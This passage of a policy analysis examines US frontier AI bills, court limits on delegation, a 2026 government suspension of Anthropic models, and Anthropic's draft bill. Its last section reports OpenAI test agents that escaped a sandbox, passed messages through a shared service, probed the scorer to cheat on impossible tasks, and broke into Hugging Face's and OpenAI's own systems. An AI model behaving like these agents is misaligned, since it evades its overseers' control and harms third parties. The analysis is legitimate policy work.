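Suppose a model would speed up medical research enough to save 3,000 lives a year, but would also add a 1 in 100 chance each year of an engineered epidemic that kills 200,000 people. The expected toll is 0.01 × 200,000, or 2,000 deaths a year, so on a simple count the benefits outweigh the risk. If the chance is really 1 in 50, the expected toll is 4,000 deaths a year, and the risk outweighs the benefits.

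Estimating this chance is a technical matter, though nobody can do it well yet. A verifier relying on evidence as limited as the 2026 laboratory trial could defend either figure.

Even perfect estimates would leave open the hardest question, which is whether the benefits justify the risk. Many people would refuse a 1 in 100 yearly chance of losing 200,000 lives at once, however many patients a model saved one at a time. Others would think it wrong to let those patients die. Virologists have no special authority to settle this disagreement, or to decide whether a company's profits count as a benefit and whether people who never use the model should bear a risk for the sake of those who do. These are choices about society's values, which Test 5 reserves for elected politicians.

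The narrow definition of harm makes this problem worse in one respect. The bill defines catastrophic risk tightly but does not define benefits. Economic growth, cheaper software, better medicine and an advantage over China could all count in a model's favour. Only weapons, unsupervised crimes and loss of control could count against it, and only above the harm threshold, so lost jobs and concentrated power would be left out. A verifier whose mandate covers a few kinds of disaster would therefore still have to put a value on nearly every benefit AI might bring the country.

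A very useful model can also satisfy the definition easily. The developer in the example could decline to install a cheap safeguard that would cut the chance of the epidemic by nine-tenths, because the model's benefits already outweigh the risk. It would be more demanding to require developers to take every precaution that costs little compared with the harm it prevents. Verifiers would also not have to add up a model's total benefits.

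Defenders can answer that no regulator can demand zero risk, so some comparison with benefits is unavoidable. The Food and Drug Administration compares benefits and risks when it approves a medicine. But the patients who benefit from a medicine are mostly the same people who bear its risks, and clinical trials measure both. With a frontier model, most of the benefits go to users and shareholders, while other people also bear the risk.

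Under the bill, Congress would decide that benefits must outweigh risks but would not say how to weigh them. The under secretary would approve the methods each verifier applies, and two licensed verifiers could weigh lives and money differently. Verifiers' reports would have to describe the methods used, and each developer would have to publish a redacted copy of its verifier's reports, so voters might learn of the difference. But no elected politician would have chosen either set of weights. The under secretary could narrow these differences through the minimum requirements for assessments, but those requirements would not have to state what counts as a benefit.

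Congress could keep more of the value choice. It could set the highest yearly probability of a mass-casualty event that it will tolerate, as Tucker wants politicians to set how resilient the financial system must be. Verifiers would then have to estimate a probability, which is hard but closer to their expertise. Alternatively, the commerce secretary could publish the weights for benefits and risks, and Congress could vote on them.

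### Suspending a model

The secretary's emergency power has a different standard. Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the secretary may suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". The model's benefits are not formally part of this finding. The secretary could therefore lawfully suspend a model in the same week that a verifier concluded its benefits outweighed its risks.

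The word "imminent" limits this power less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is already a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass harm. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to be present or impending, but the harm could be years away. A company that honestly reported a material risk of helping weapon-makers would supply much of the evidence for an order against itself. A judge might give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require the harm to be close, but the drafters could remove the doubt by stating that requirement in the bill.

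The secretary can begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip both if the danger is too close to allow for them. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, at which the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The secretary may appoint the hearing officer and makes the final decision. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days.

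A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times but must make a new finding each time. Congress receives a copy of every order within three days. Anyone who breaks an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation can bring ten years in prison.

Courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except on a constitutional claim. The secretary could therefore suspend a product launch for 45 days, let the order lapse, and never have to defend it in court on any other ground. The bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts, so the secretary could not extend the delay indefinitely that way, but 45 days can matter a great deal to a company in a close race with competitors.

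The act also has a technical weakness. Before making a finding, the department must apply any methods the secretary has published for assessing the danger, but if there are none, it doesn't have to make a technical assessment. This gives a secretary who wants more discretion a reason not to publish. Test 4 would instead favour letting the department issue final orders only after it had published a method and outside scientists had criticised it.

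Section 8 would also be the only way any federal official, including the president, could limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A narrow mandate usually restrains only the body that holds it, but this one would also stop a president from using an older, vaguer law to reach the same result.

### What the Constitution lets Congress delegate

American courts apply a test that is much easier to meet than Tucker's. Congress may not give away its legislative power, but it may leave decisions to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court restated that Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority.

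The case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect "sufficient" contributions from carriers, and set no cap. In early 2022 the charge was 25.2% of a carrier's projected revenue from the services covered. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that Congress had given the FCC an unlimited power to tax.

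The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that "sufficient" set both a floor and a ceiling, because the statute said whom the fund should serve and which services it could support. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a Harvard Law Review comment on the case, describes the ruling as unsurprising. It calls the nondelegation doctrine "remarkably lax" and notes that the Court has struck down statutes under it only twice, both times in 1935.

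By that reasoning, the FRONTIER Act would probably survive a court challenge. "Acceptable" is no vaguer than "sufficient", and the definition of catastrophic risk limits the official's authority, as the list of beneficiaries limited the FCC's. This is the clearest way a narrow subject helps in court. A statute that let an official prevent "harmful AI" would set a much less definite limit, though given the Court's record it might also survive.

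The private verifiers raise a separate issue, which is when the government can give power to private parties. The Court struck down a 1930s law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of their industry, then approved another in which private parties only made recommendations to a government agency. It upheld the telephone fund because the private company that runs it answers to the FCC, which can revise the company's figures. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which wants stricter limits on agencies, complained in *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers’ Research* that the FCC had handed the job to "self-interested industry insiders".

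The bill's verifiers would also be subordinate in most respects. The under secretary licenses them, sets minimum requirements for their work and can order a new assessment to check an earlier one. Only the secretary can suspend a model. The arrangement would be more vulnerable if the under secretary's rules made a verifier's recommendations binding without review by an official, because a private firm would then be telling another company what to do.

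Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The bill expressly authorises suspensions, so a developer would struggle to argue that Congress did not mean to grant that power. The doctrine would be a much greater obstacle to an official who tried to license AI models under an old law on unfair trade, or to an under secretary who used the rules on safety frameworks to limit job losses. The bill's protection here comes from explicit drafting, which is easier when the list of hazards is short.

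In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although an agency still has discretion where Congress has granted it. A judge would therefore decide whether a wave of linked frauds is "a single incident" without deferring to the Commerce Department. But once a risk fell within the definition, the judge would review officials' assessment of it much more leniently, and could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

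### The end of insulation for most American regulators

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, has larger consequences for Tucker's argument. President Trump had dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a cause that the statute allowed. The Court held, six to three, that Congress could not protect them from such dismissals, because the president must be able to remove at will any officer who exercises his executive power. That power includes making binding rules, investigating companies and suing them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the decision explicitly overrules *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case on which such protections had rested.

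The Court left open whether the Federal Reserve is an exception because it resembles the early national banks. An AI regulator has no comparable history to appeal to. On the same day, according to Ballotpedia, the Court ruled five to four that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to remove, could stay in office while her case continued. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was "extraordinarily broad" and might even weaken the protections of ordinary civil servants.

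Congress therefore almost certainly cannot create an insulated agency with power to make rules for AI developers or suspend their models. Test 3 thus loses much of its practical value in the United States, whatever its merits in theory. Congress may have more freedom to insulate a body that only tests models and publishes its findings, because the Court accepted that not every office carries executive power. It might then be able to protect the testers from removal, but not the official who acts on their results.

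The FRONTIER Act does not try to insulate the regulator from political control. The secretary appoints the under secretary, who has no fixed term, and the president can dismiss the secretary. The secretary must consult the under secretary on an emergency order but may ignore the advice. As with the 2024 Senate bill, an elected president would answer for these decisions, which makes the vagueness of "acceptable levels" less serious. But here the Senate would not vote on the under secretary, so elected politicians would have one less chance to examine the official who does most of the work.

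Political control also exposes the regulator to the pressures that Test 3 is about. An administration close to the industry could raise the coverage thresholds, license lenient verifiers and never issue an order. A hostile one could suspend a disfavoured company's model for 45 days. The Commerce Department already handles decisions worth billions to technology companies. Lau and colleagues report that in November House Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions about a customer suspected of smuggling chips. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure in that case. Whatever the investigation finds, a secretary who could suspend AI models would face more pressure of this kind.

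### An office in one line

The bill does little to set up the office it relies on. One line in the definitions provides for an under secretary and specifies who makes the appointment. The bill would authorise no money or special hiring powers for the office. Large developers would pay a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

On June 4, before introducing H.R. 9925, its sponsors released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It gave the oversight work to CAISI, the existing Commerce Department centre that tests models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would have established the centre in law and given it $300 million over three years. H.R. 9925 leaves out the money and does not mention the centre.

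Congress could still pay for the office through an ordinary spending law, and the secretary could lend it staff from CAISI. But the 180 days would start at enactment, before the office had hired anyone to write the rules. The chemical security program shows that building an inspectorate can take a long time even with a clear statute.

Delay would also postpone a very large developer's duty to hire a verifier, which begins a year after the under secretary first licenses a verifier with room for a client. If the office never issued such a licence, the duty would never begin.

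### Preemption beyond the federal mandate

Section 9 would immediately preempt state law by barring states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. But "new" could be read to spare laws already in force, so a court might have to decide whether the clause does what its sponsors intended.

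If it does, large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish a federal safety framework, while California could no longer enforce their duty to follow their existing one. The gap would last longer for verification, which depends on the first licence.

Some gaps would be permanent. The federal duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but the preemption clause covers every company that builds, trains or owns an AI model. Suppose a small firm uses a tenth of that computing power to train a specialist biology model that is unusually good at designing toxins. The under secretary could not require the firm to disclose its safety tests because it is below the federal threshold, and California could not require it because disclosure about catastrophic risk is a preempted subject. If the under secretary raised the threshold, more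 companies would fall into the same gap.

The clause is also broader than the federal duties on incidents. It covers reports to a state about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no minimum size, while federal law would require reports of only four kinds of incident. A state could not make developers report a failed safeguard that injured ten adults, even if the failure fell outside all four federal categories.

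These gaps weaken the case for a narrow mandate, which assumes that elected legislatures can still regulate whatever the regulator may not. The simplest fix would be to preempt a state requirement only where a federal duty applies to the same company and the same risk.

The bill would still let states apply general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. California's suit against OpenAI, which relies on consumer and nuisance law, would probably survive, though OpenAI might argue that an injunction on how it tests its models would itself be a new obligation on a developer.

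Preemption was already the most opposed part of the June draft, which for three years would have blocked state laws on how developers build models. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that the critics included Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, while two technology trade associations supported the draft. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". H.R. 9925 preempts fewer subjects, but neither its preemption nor its regulatory powers have an expiry date.

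### The November redraft

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the House could then vote in December on a package that combined the bill with other parts of the June draft (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that by the end of November Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without her fellow sponsor, Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Her version would preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. A state rule for the small biology firm would presumably survive, since the federal bill places no duty on that firm. Developers would lose the single national standard that makes a federal law attractive to them, so she may find it harder to win Republican votes.

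Trahan would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Khan objects that there is no accepted way to measure recursive self-improvement, but that is a weaker objection to a duty to disclose than to a power to suspend.

H.R. 9925 will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027. Trahan could then introduce her own version in a House with a Democratic majority.

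## Anthropic's draft bill: listed risks and a judge's order

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend an AI model. In June 2026, without any such law, the secretary used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline. Four months later, it emerged that Anthropic had drafted a bill under which only a judge could suspend a model, and only for danger from one of three listed risks.

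### The June suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable was for the general public and refused many hacking requests, while a small group of trusted organisations used Mythos for defensive security work.

On June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own staff, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it cut off everyone.

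Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. A 2018 export control statute lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department does this through an "is informed" letter, which is confidential and takes effect at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department had often used such letters to restrict semiconductor exports to China, but never this broadly.

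Neither ground fits the order well. The regulation concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the letter covered even a schoolteacher in Denmark. A chatbot user also receives answers, not the model itself, and Commerce had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power.

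Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) still found the authority plausible, because export law covers information needed to develop controlled items and some of a model's answers might count as such information. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more doubtful, since the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic chose to negotiate, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) recounts.

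The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser whom Rozenshtein quotes, said this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

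In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor, and complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later tested eight other models, some of them much weaker, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost no additional capability, but that evidence comes from the company whose product was at stake.

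On June 26 Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that, by its own account, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also stopped harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for joint research. Congress had not required any of this. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

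Cyber capability is on most proposed lists of AI hazards, so confining officials to a list would not have prevented the June order. The Commerce Department had no published standard for how dangerous a model must be to justify an order, and it gave Anthropic no hearing before the order took effect. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the department's official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

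Voters could in principle hold the president responsible, but they can hardly judge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Some observers suspected, perhaps wrongly, that the administration was punishing a company it disliked, and a confidential letter could not reassure them.

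### From four risks to three

Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, arguing that government should be able to block dangerous models. The framework would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's. Because of the spending criterion, the rules would also apply to a laboratory that spends heavily but has nothing to sell. The FRONTIER Act would leave such a laboratory in its lowest tier.

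The framework lists four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. The last means AI systems doing research themselves, including research that produces better AI. Anthropic included this risk because it could speed up or worsen the other three.

The framework offers several options for designing the power to block models. An agency could block a model if an independent evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, or if the developer had skipped an evaluation or given the evaluator too little time or access. To prevent abuse, a legislature could require the agency to sue for any remedy, or bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

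The draft bill is more restrictive. It would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above California's threshold. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Politico revealed the bill on October 16, and Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the text, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

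Automated research is therefore no longer a ground for blocking a model, though the draft's testing duties might still cover it. The press accounts give no reason for the change. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because some of the company's ideas, such as its proposals on pacing AI development, were too new to turn into legislative language.

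A simpler explanation is that automated research could create an imminent danger only by leading to a weapon, an attack or an escaped model, which are already on the list. A court could therefore act on an escaped model but not on the research programme that was about to produce it.

Neither the framework nor the draft lists chemical or nuclear weapons. The nerve agent attack on a theatre in the earlier example could meet California's definition of catastrophe, but it would give the federal government no ground to block the model that helped the attacker.

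### Who else could act

Under the draft, Commerce would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

This would plainly rule out a direct shutdown order from the Pentagon, but it might not rule out another letter like the one in June. That letter required a licence for foreign users without formally suspending anything. Anthropic shut the models down because it could not separate those users from the rest. A government lawyer could argue that the export control statute still allowed such a letter. If Congress wants a judge to approve every order that in practice takes a model offline, the bill has to mention export controls.

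The draft would also override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and the reporting of serious incidents, the same subjects that the FRONTIER Act would preempt. According to Cimino, states could still protect children and whistleblowers, their common law on liability would survive, and ambiguous wording would favour the states. After criticism, he said Anthropic would revise the text to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.

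In June the company had opposed any preemption unless the federal law met or exceeded the strongest measures in its framework. The draft does not appear to meet that condition, because the framework would let an agency seek a ban on new releases when a developer had skipped its evaluation, while the draft, as reported, would allow a model to be blocked only if it posed an imminent danger.

### A dangerous model, day by day

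Suppose a company has been selling a model for several months when its outside evaluator begins a periodic review. The evaluator tests the model on a replica of the network that controls a regional power grid. The model takes over the network without human help, and the safeguards do not stop it. Only the 72-hour interval below comes from the draft, and the other intervals are guesses.

The evaluator first sees the result on day 5 and finishes the assessment on day 20. In between, it repeats the attack and checks whether ordinary customers could get the same behaviour, which makes the finding much harder to dismiss. But the evaluator has 72 hours from completing the assessment to tell Commerce of an "imminent enumerated risk", so its deadline is day 23, 18 days after it first had reason to worry.

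Commerce receives the report on day 23. Because the finding comes from outside the government, an official with a grudge against the company would find it harder to invent a case. But the company may pay the evaluator, as long as the fee does not depend on the result, and an evaluator that hopes for more work may still hesitate to call a danger imminent. The framework had suggested that a government agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, which would reduce this pressure.

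Commerce then must decide whether it agrees. Its testers at CAISI might need a week to reproduce the attack, which takes the case to day 30. An elected administration has now taken responsibility for the claim. But the press accounts mention no deadline for deciding, and no other agency could act if the secretary preferred to leave the company alone.

On day 30 Commerce applies to the court. In an emergency, federal judges can normally grant a temporary restraining order within a day or so, before a full hearing. The model could be offline on day 31 if the bill leaves that procedure available, but probably not until after day 45 if the judge must first hear experts from both sides. Anthropic's framework had raised the possibility of fast-tracked lawsuits and of provisional measures that lapse unless a court upholds them, but the accounts of the draft mention neither.

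In the quicker version, 26 days pass between the first worrying test and the suspension, and the judge takes up one of those days. Rather than removing the judge, Congress could save more time by giving Commerce a deadline and requiring evaluators to report an alarming result before they finish their assessment.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company must wait for court review while its model is already suspended. A bill could instead let the secretary suspend a model for a week, after which the order would end unless a judge extended it. That would protect the public during the first days and still give the company an early hearing.

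### What a judge adds

A court would have been useful in June because the two sides gave incompatible accounts of the same bypass. A judge could have made the government produce its evidence and let Anthropic's engineers respond to it, in a closed hearing if necessary. The government might have shown an imminent danger of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage if Sacks was right about the cyber weapon, but probably not if eight other models could produce the same exploit.

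Judges already decide cases about heart valves and semiconductor design by hearing expert witnesses, though most know as little about those subjects as they do about AI models. Here the judge would only have to decide whether the evidence supported Commerce's claim about how dangerous a model was. Sending every case to one court would also let its judges gain some experience. None of this helps if the science is too weak for experts to agree on, as it largely is for biological uplift. A judge would then either defer to the government, which would make the court's review a formality, or demand proof that nobody can supply.

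Court approval has another advantage after *Trump v. Slaughter*. Federal judges hold office for life, so requiring their approval involves someone the president cannot dismiss without creating an agency insulated from the president. The usual objection that voters cannot remove judges is weaker here, because an elected administration must make the request and the judge can only grant or refuse it.

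For the same reason, requiring a judge's order meets only half of Test 3. A court can stop an administration from abusing the power against a company it dislikes, but it cannot force an administration that is too friendly to the industry to bring a case, so politicians could still relax a promised limit by doing nothing.

### When is a danger imminent?

Critics of the draft also worry that the government would have to wait too long before blocking a model. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate whose exchange with Anthropic's chief executive appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, said the draft seemed to create an "enormously high bar" for doing so.

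The problem differs between the three risks. A model may give crucial help with a biological weapon months before the attack. The danger does not look imminent when the model gives the help, and suspending the model just before the attack would be too late because the attacker already has the advice. A cyberattack can follow within hours of a model finding a flaw, leaving no time for a 72-hour report. If a model has evaded its developer's controls by copying itself to other computers, a court order against the developer may not reach the copies.

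Defenders can reply that blocking is a last resort. Testing, published reports and outside evaluation are supposed to catch problems much earlier, and a strict emergency standard keeps officials from treating every new model as an emergency. This reply is persuasive only if something makes developers act on the earlier findings. A developer that read a worrying evaluation and continued anyway would face bad publicity, but Commerce could not get the model blocked until the danger was imminent.

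Cimino described a different test, saying the company wanted Commerce, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, to be able to ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". Evaluators can test for both before anyone plans an attack, whereas whether a danger is imminent depends largely on what other people intend to do. Anthropic could bring its draft closer to its stated aim by replacing "imminent" with Cimino's wording, though "insufficient" is as vague as the similar wording in the 2024 Senate bill.

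### A company drafting its regulator's limits

Anthropic has an obvious interest in how hard it is to block a model, because it sells some of the most capable ones and has already lost two of them for 18 days. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz argued that the company seemed more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than worried about whether the government could enforce them on everyone. He also thought it was using the last weeks of a Republican Congress to trade important state laws for some transparency and little enforcement. The post quotes Ketan Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating developers by their spending, calling the bill "astonishingly bad".

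OpenAI is also trying to shape the law. Khan notes that it released its June blueprint in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's donation went to a group called Public First, while a rival fund, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million in 2026 to elect supporters of lighter regulation.

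Cimino answered that congressional offices had wanted to see the June framework written as a bill, and that the company shared the text with a few of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed to decisions that had lost the company money or favour, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz accepted that those losses were real. Companies also know things about their models that legislators need to know, so excluding them from the drafting would make the law worse.

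Outsiders cannot settle what Anthropic's motives were, so it is more useful to ask which clauses a disinterested drafter might have written. Such a drafter could easily have required a judge's order, since any company could face an official who disliked it. The preemption clause is much harder to defend because it would remove state duties that already bind Anthropic, in return for a federal blocking power that the government might never manage to use.

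Narrow mandates are especially open to this kind of influence because a company can get most of what it wants by changing a few words before the law passes, such as adding "imminent" or leaving chemical weapons off the list. Under a broad mandate, companies spend years lobbying the regulator over what its powers mean. Lobbying a legislature is better than lobbying officials in one way, because elected members have to vote on the words. But that protects the public only if people can read the text before the vote, and in this case they learned of it because somebody gave it to a journalist.

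### Weaker than the FRONTIER Act

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, took a milder view. In comments that Mowshowitz also quotes, he called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing an actual bill, which he said was more than other frontier developers had done. But he thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in key ways, and said new bills should go further than a compromise from July because the political mood had since moved towards safety.

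He identified two main weaknesses, the emergency power and rulemaking, which he described as very strong in the FRONTIER Act and "almost nonexistent" in Anthropic's draft. He acknowledged that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit both, because a president hostile to a particular AI company could abuse them more easily than anything else in the bill. Events in June had shown that this fear was realistic. He preferred Anthropic's terms for auditors, who would work on an ongoing basis and have better access to information, though he thought the access clause might conflict with the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

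The draft does better than the FRONTIER Act on Test 5 because it leaves so little to rulemaking that officials would have few chances to make value choices that belong to politicians. For the same reason, Congress would have to amend the law whenever the list or the thresholds went out of date. In its own framework, Anthropic expected the list of risks to need adjusting as knowledge improved, and wanted an agency to review the coverage criteria at least once a year.

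## The Hugging Face attack: loss of control under narrow definitions

SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework all cover the danger of an AI system evading its developer's control. This happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when software agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by running programs themselves) got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Neither OpenAI nor outside investigators reported any death or injury, so the attack is a good test of definitions written with mass casualties in mind.

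### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to attack a practice target from inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company reduced safeguards for these tests to see what its models could do. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, played a smaller part.

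Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agents were not supposed to communicate, but they found they could leave messages in a shared service for installing software. That service also gave them a way onto the internet.

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

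The accounts differ slightly on the motive. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions to the tasks, while Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents already had the right answers but assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. It did not, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

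The attack did limited damage. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. By July 19, other agents had gained administrator control of a computing cluster inside OpenAI. The company said none of this affected its customers' data.

Hugging Face found the intrusion on its own systems and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and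 told the public on July 21.

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing the same, but those on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On July 5 staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the software service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

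### The same attack under four definitions

The table shows how each text would have applied had it been in force that summer, assuming both models were large enough to be covered.

| Text | Is it a catastrophic risk? | Must OpenAI report it? | Could officials intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-only mandate (the 2024 Senate bill) | It is a listed cyber risk, and the bill sets no minimum harm | The review process covers test results filed before a release, not incidents during testing | Not against the internal model, because the power to prohibit covers only deployment |
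| SB 53 | The conduct fits, but the actual harm was far too small | Probably not, because nobody was hurt | No official can order a change; the attorney general can seek fines for violations |
| FRONTIER Act | The conduct fits, but the actual harm was far too small | Yes, within 72 hours, if "loss of control" includes escaping a sandbox | The under secretary could order a new assessment; a suspension needs an imminent catastrophic risk |
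| Anthropic's June framework | The conduct fits, but the actual harm was far too small | Probably not, because nobody was hurt | Only after a listed violation, such as a missing or inadequate evaluation |

The answers about catastrophic risk need qualifying because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define a risk by what could happen. Agents that took over dozens of servers at a technology company might have done more than $1 billion of damage at a bank. Whether that risk was "material" depends partly on whether the agents would have attacked a bank if doing so had seemed useful for their task.

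Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to investigate that question. According to The Decoder, METR had called for investigators to examine whether agents would engage in more severe behaviour under different circumstances. But the terms METR agreed with OpenAI left this out, along with how training had produced the behaviour and whether the company's planned remedies would work.

### A few words about injury

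The reporting duties depend on the definition of a "critical safety incident". SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework all use the term for four kinds of event: stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and deception of the developer. They differ on whether someone must be hurt for an event to count.

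Under SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, stolen weights and loss of control count as reportable incidents only if they lead to death or bodily injury. Anthropic's framework drops that condition for stolen weights but keeps it for loss of control. OpenAI could therefore probably have kept the Hugging Face attack from the government under that framework, even though it names loss of control as one of its four priority risks. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, drops the condition for both.

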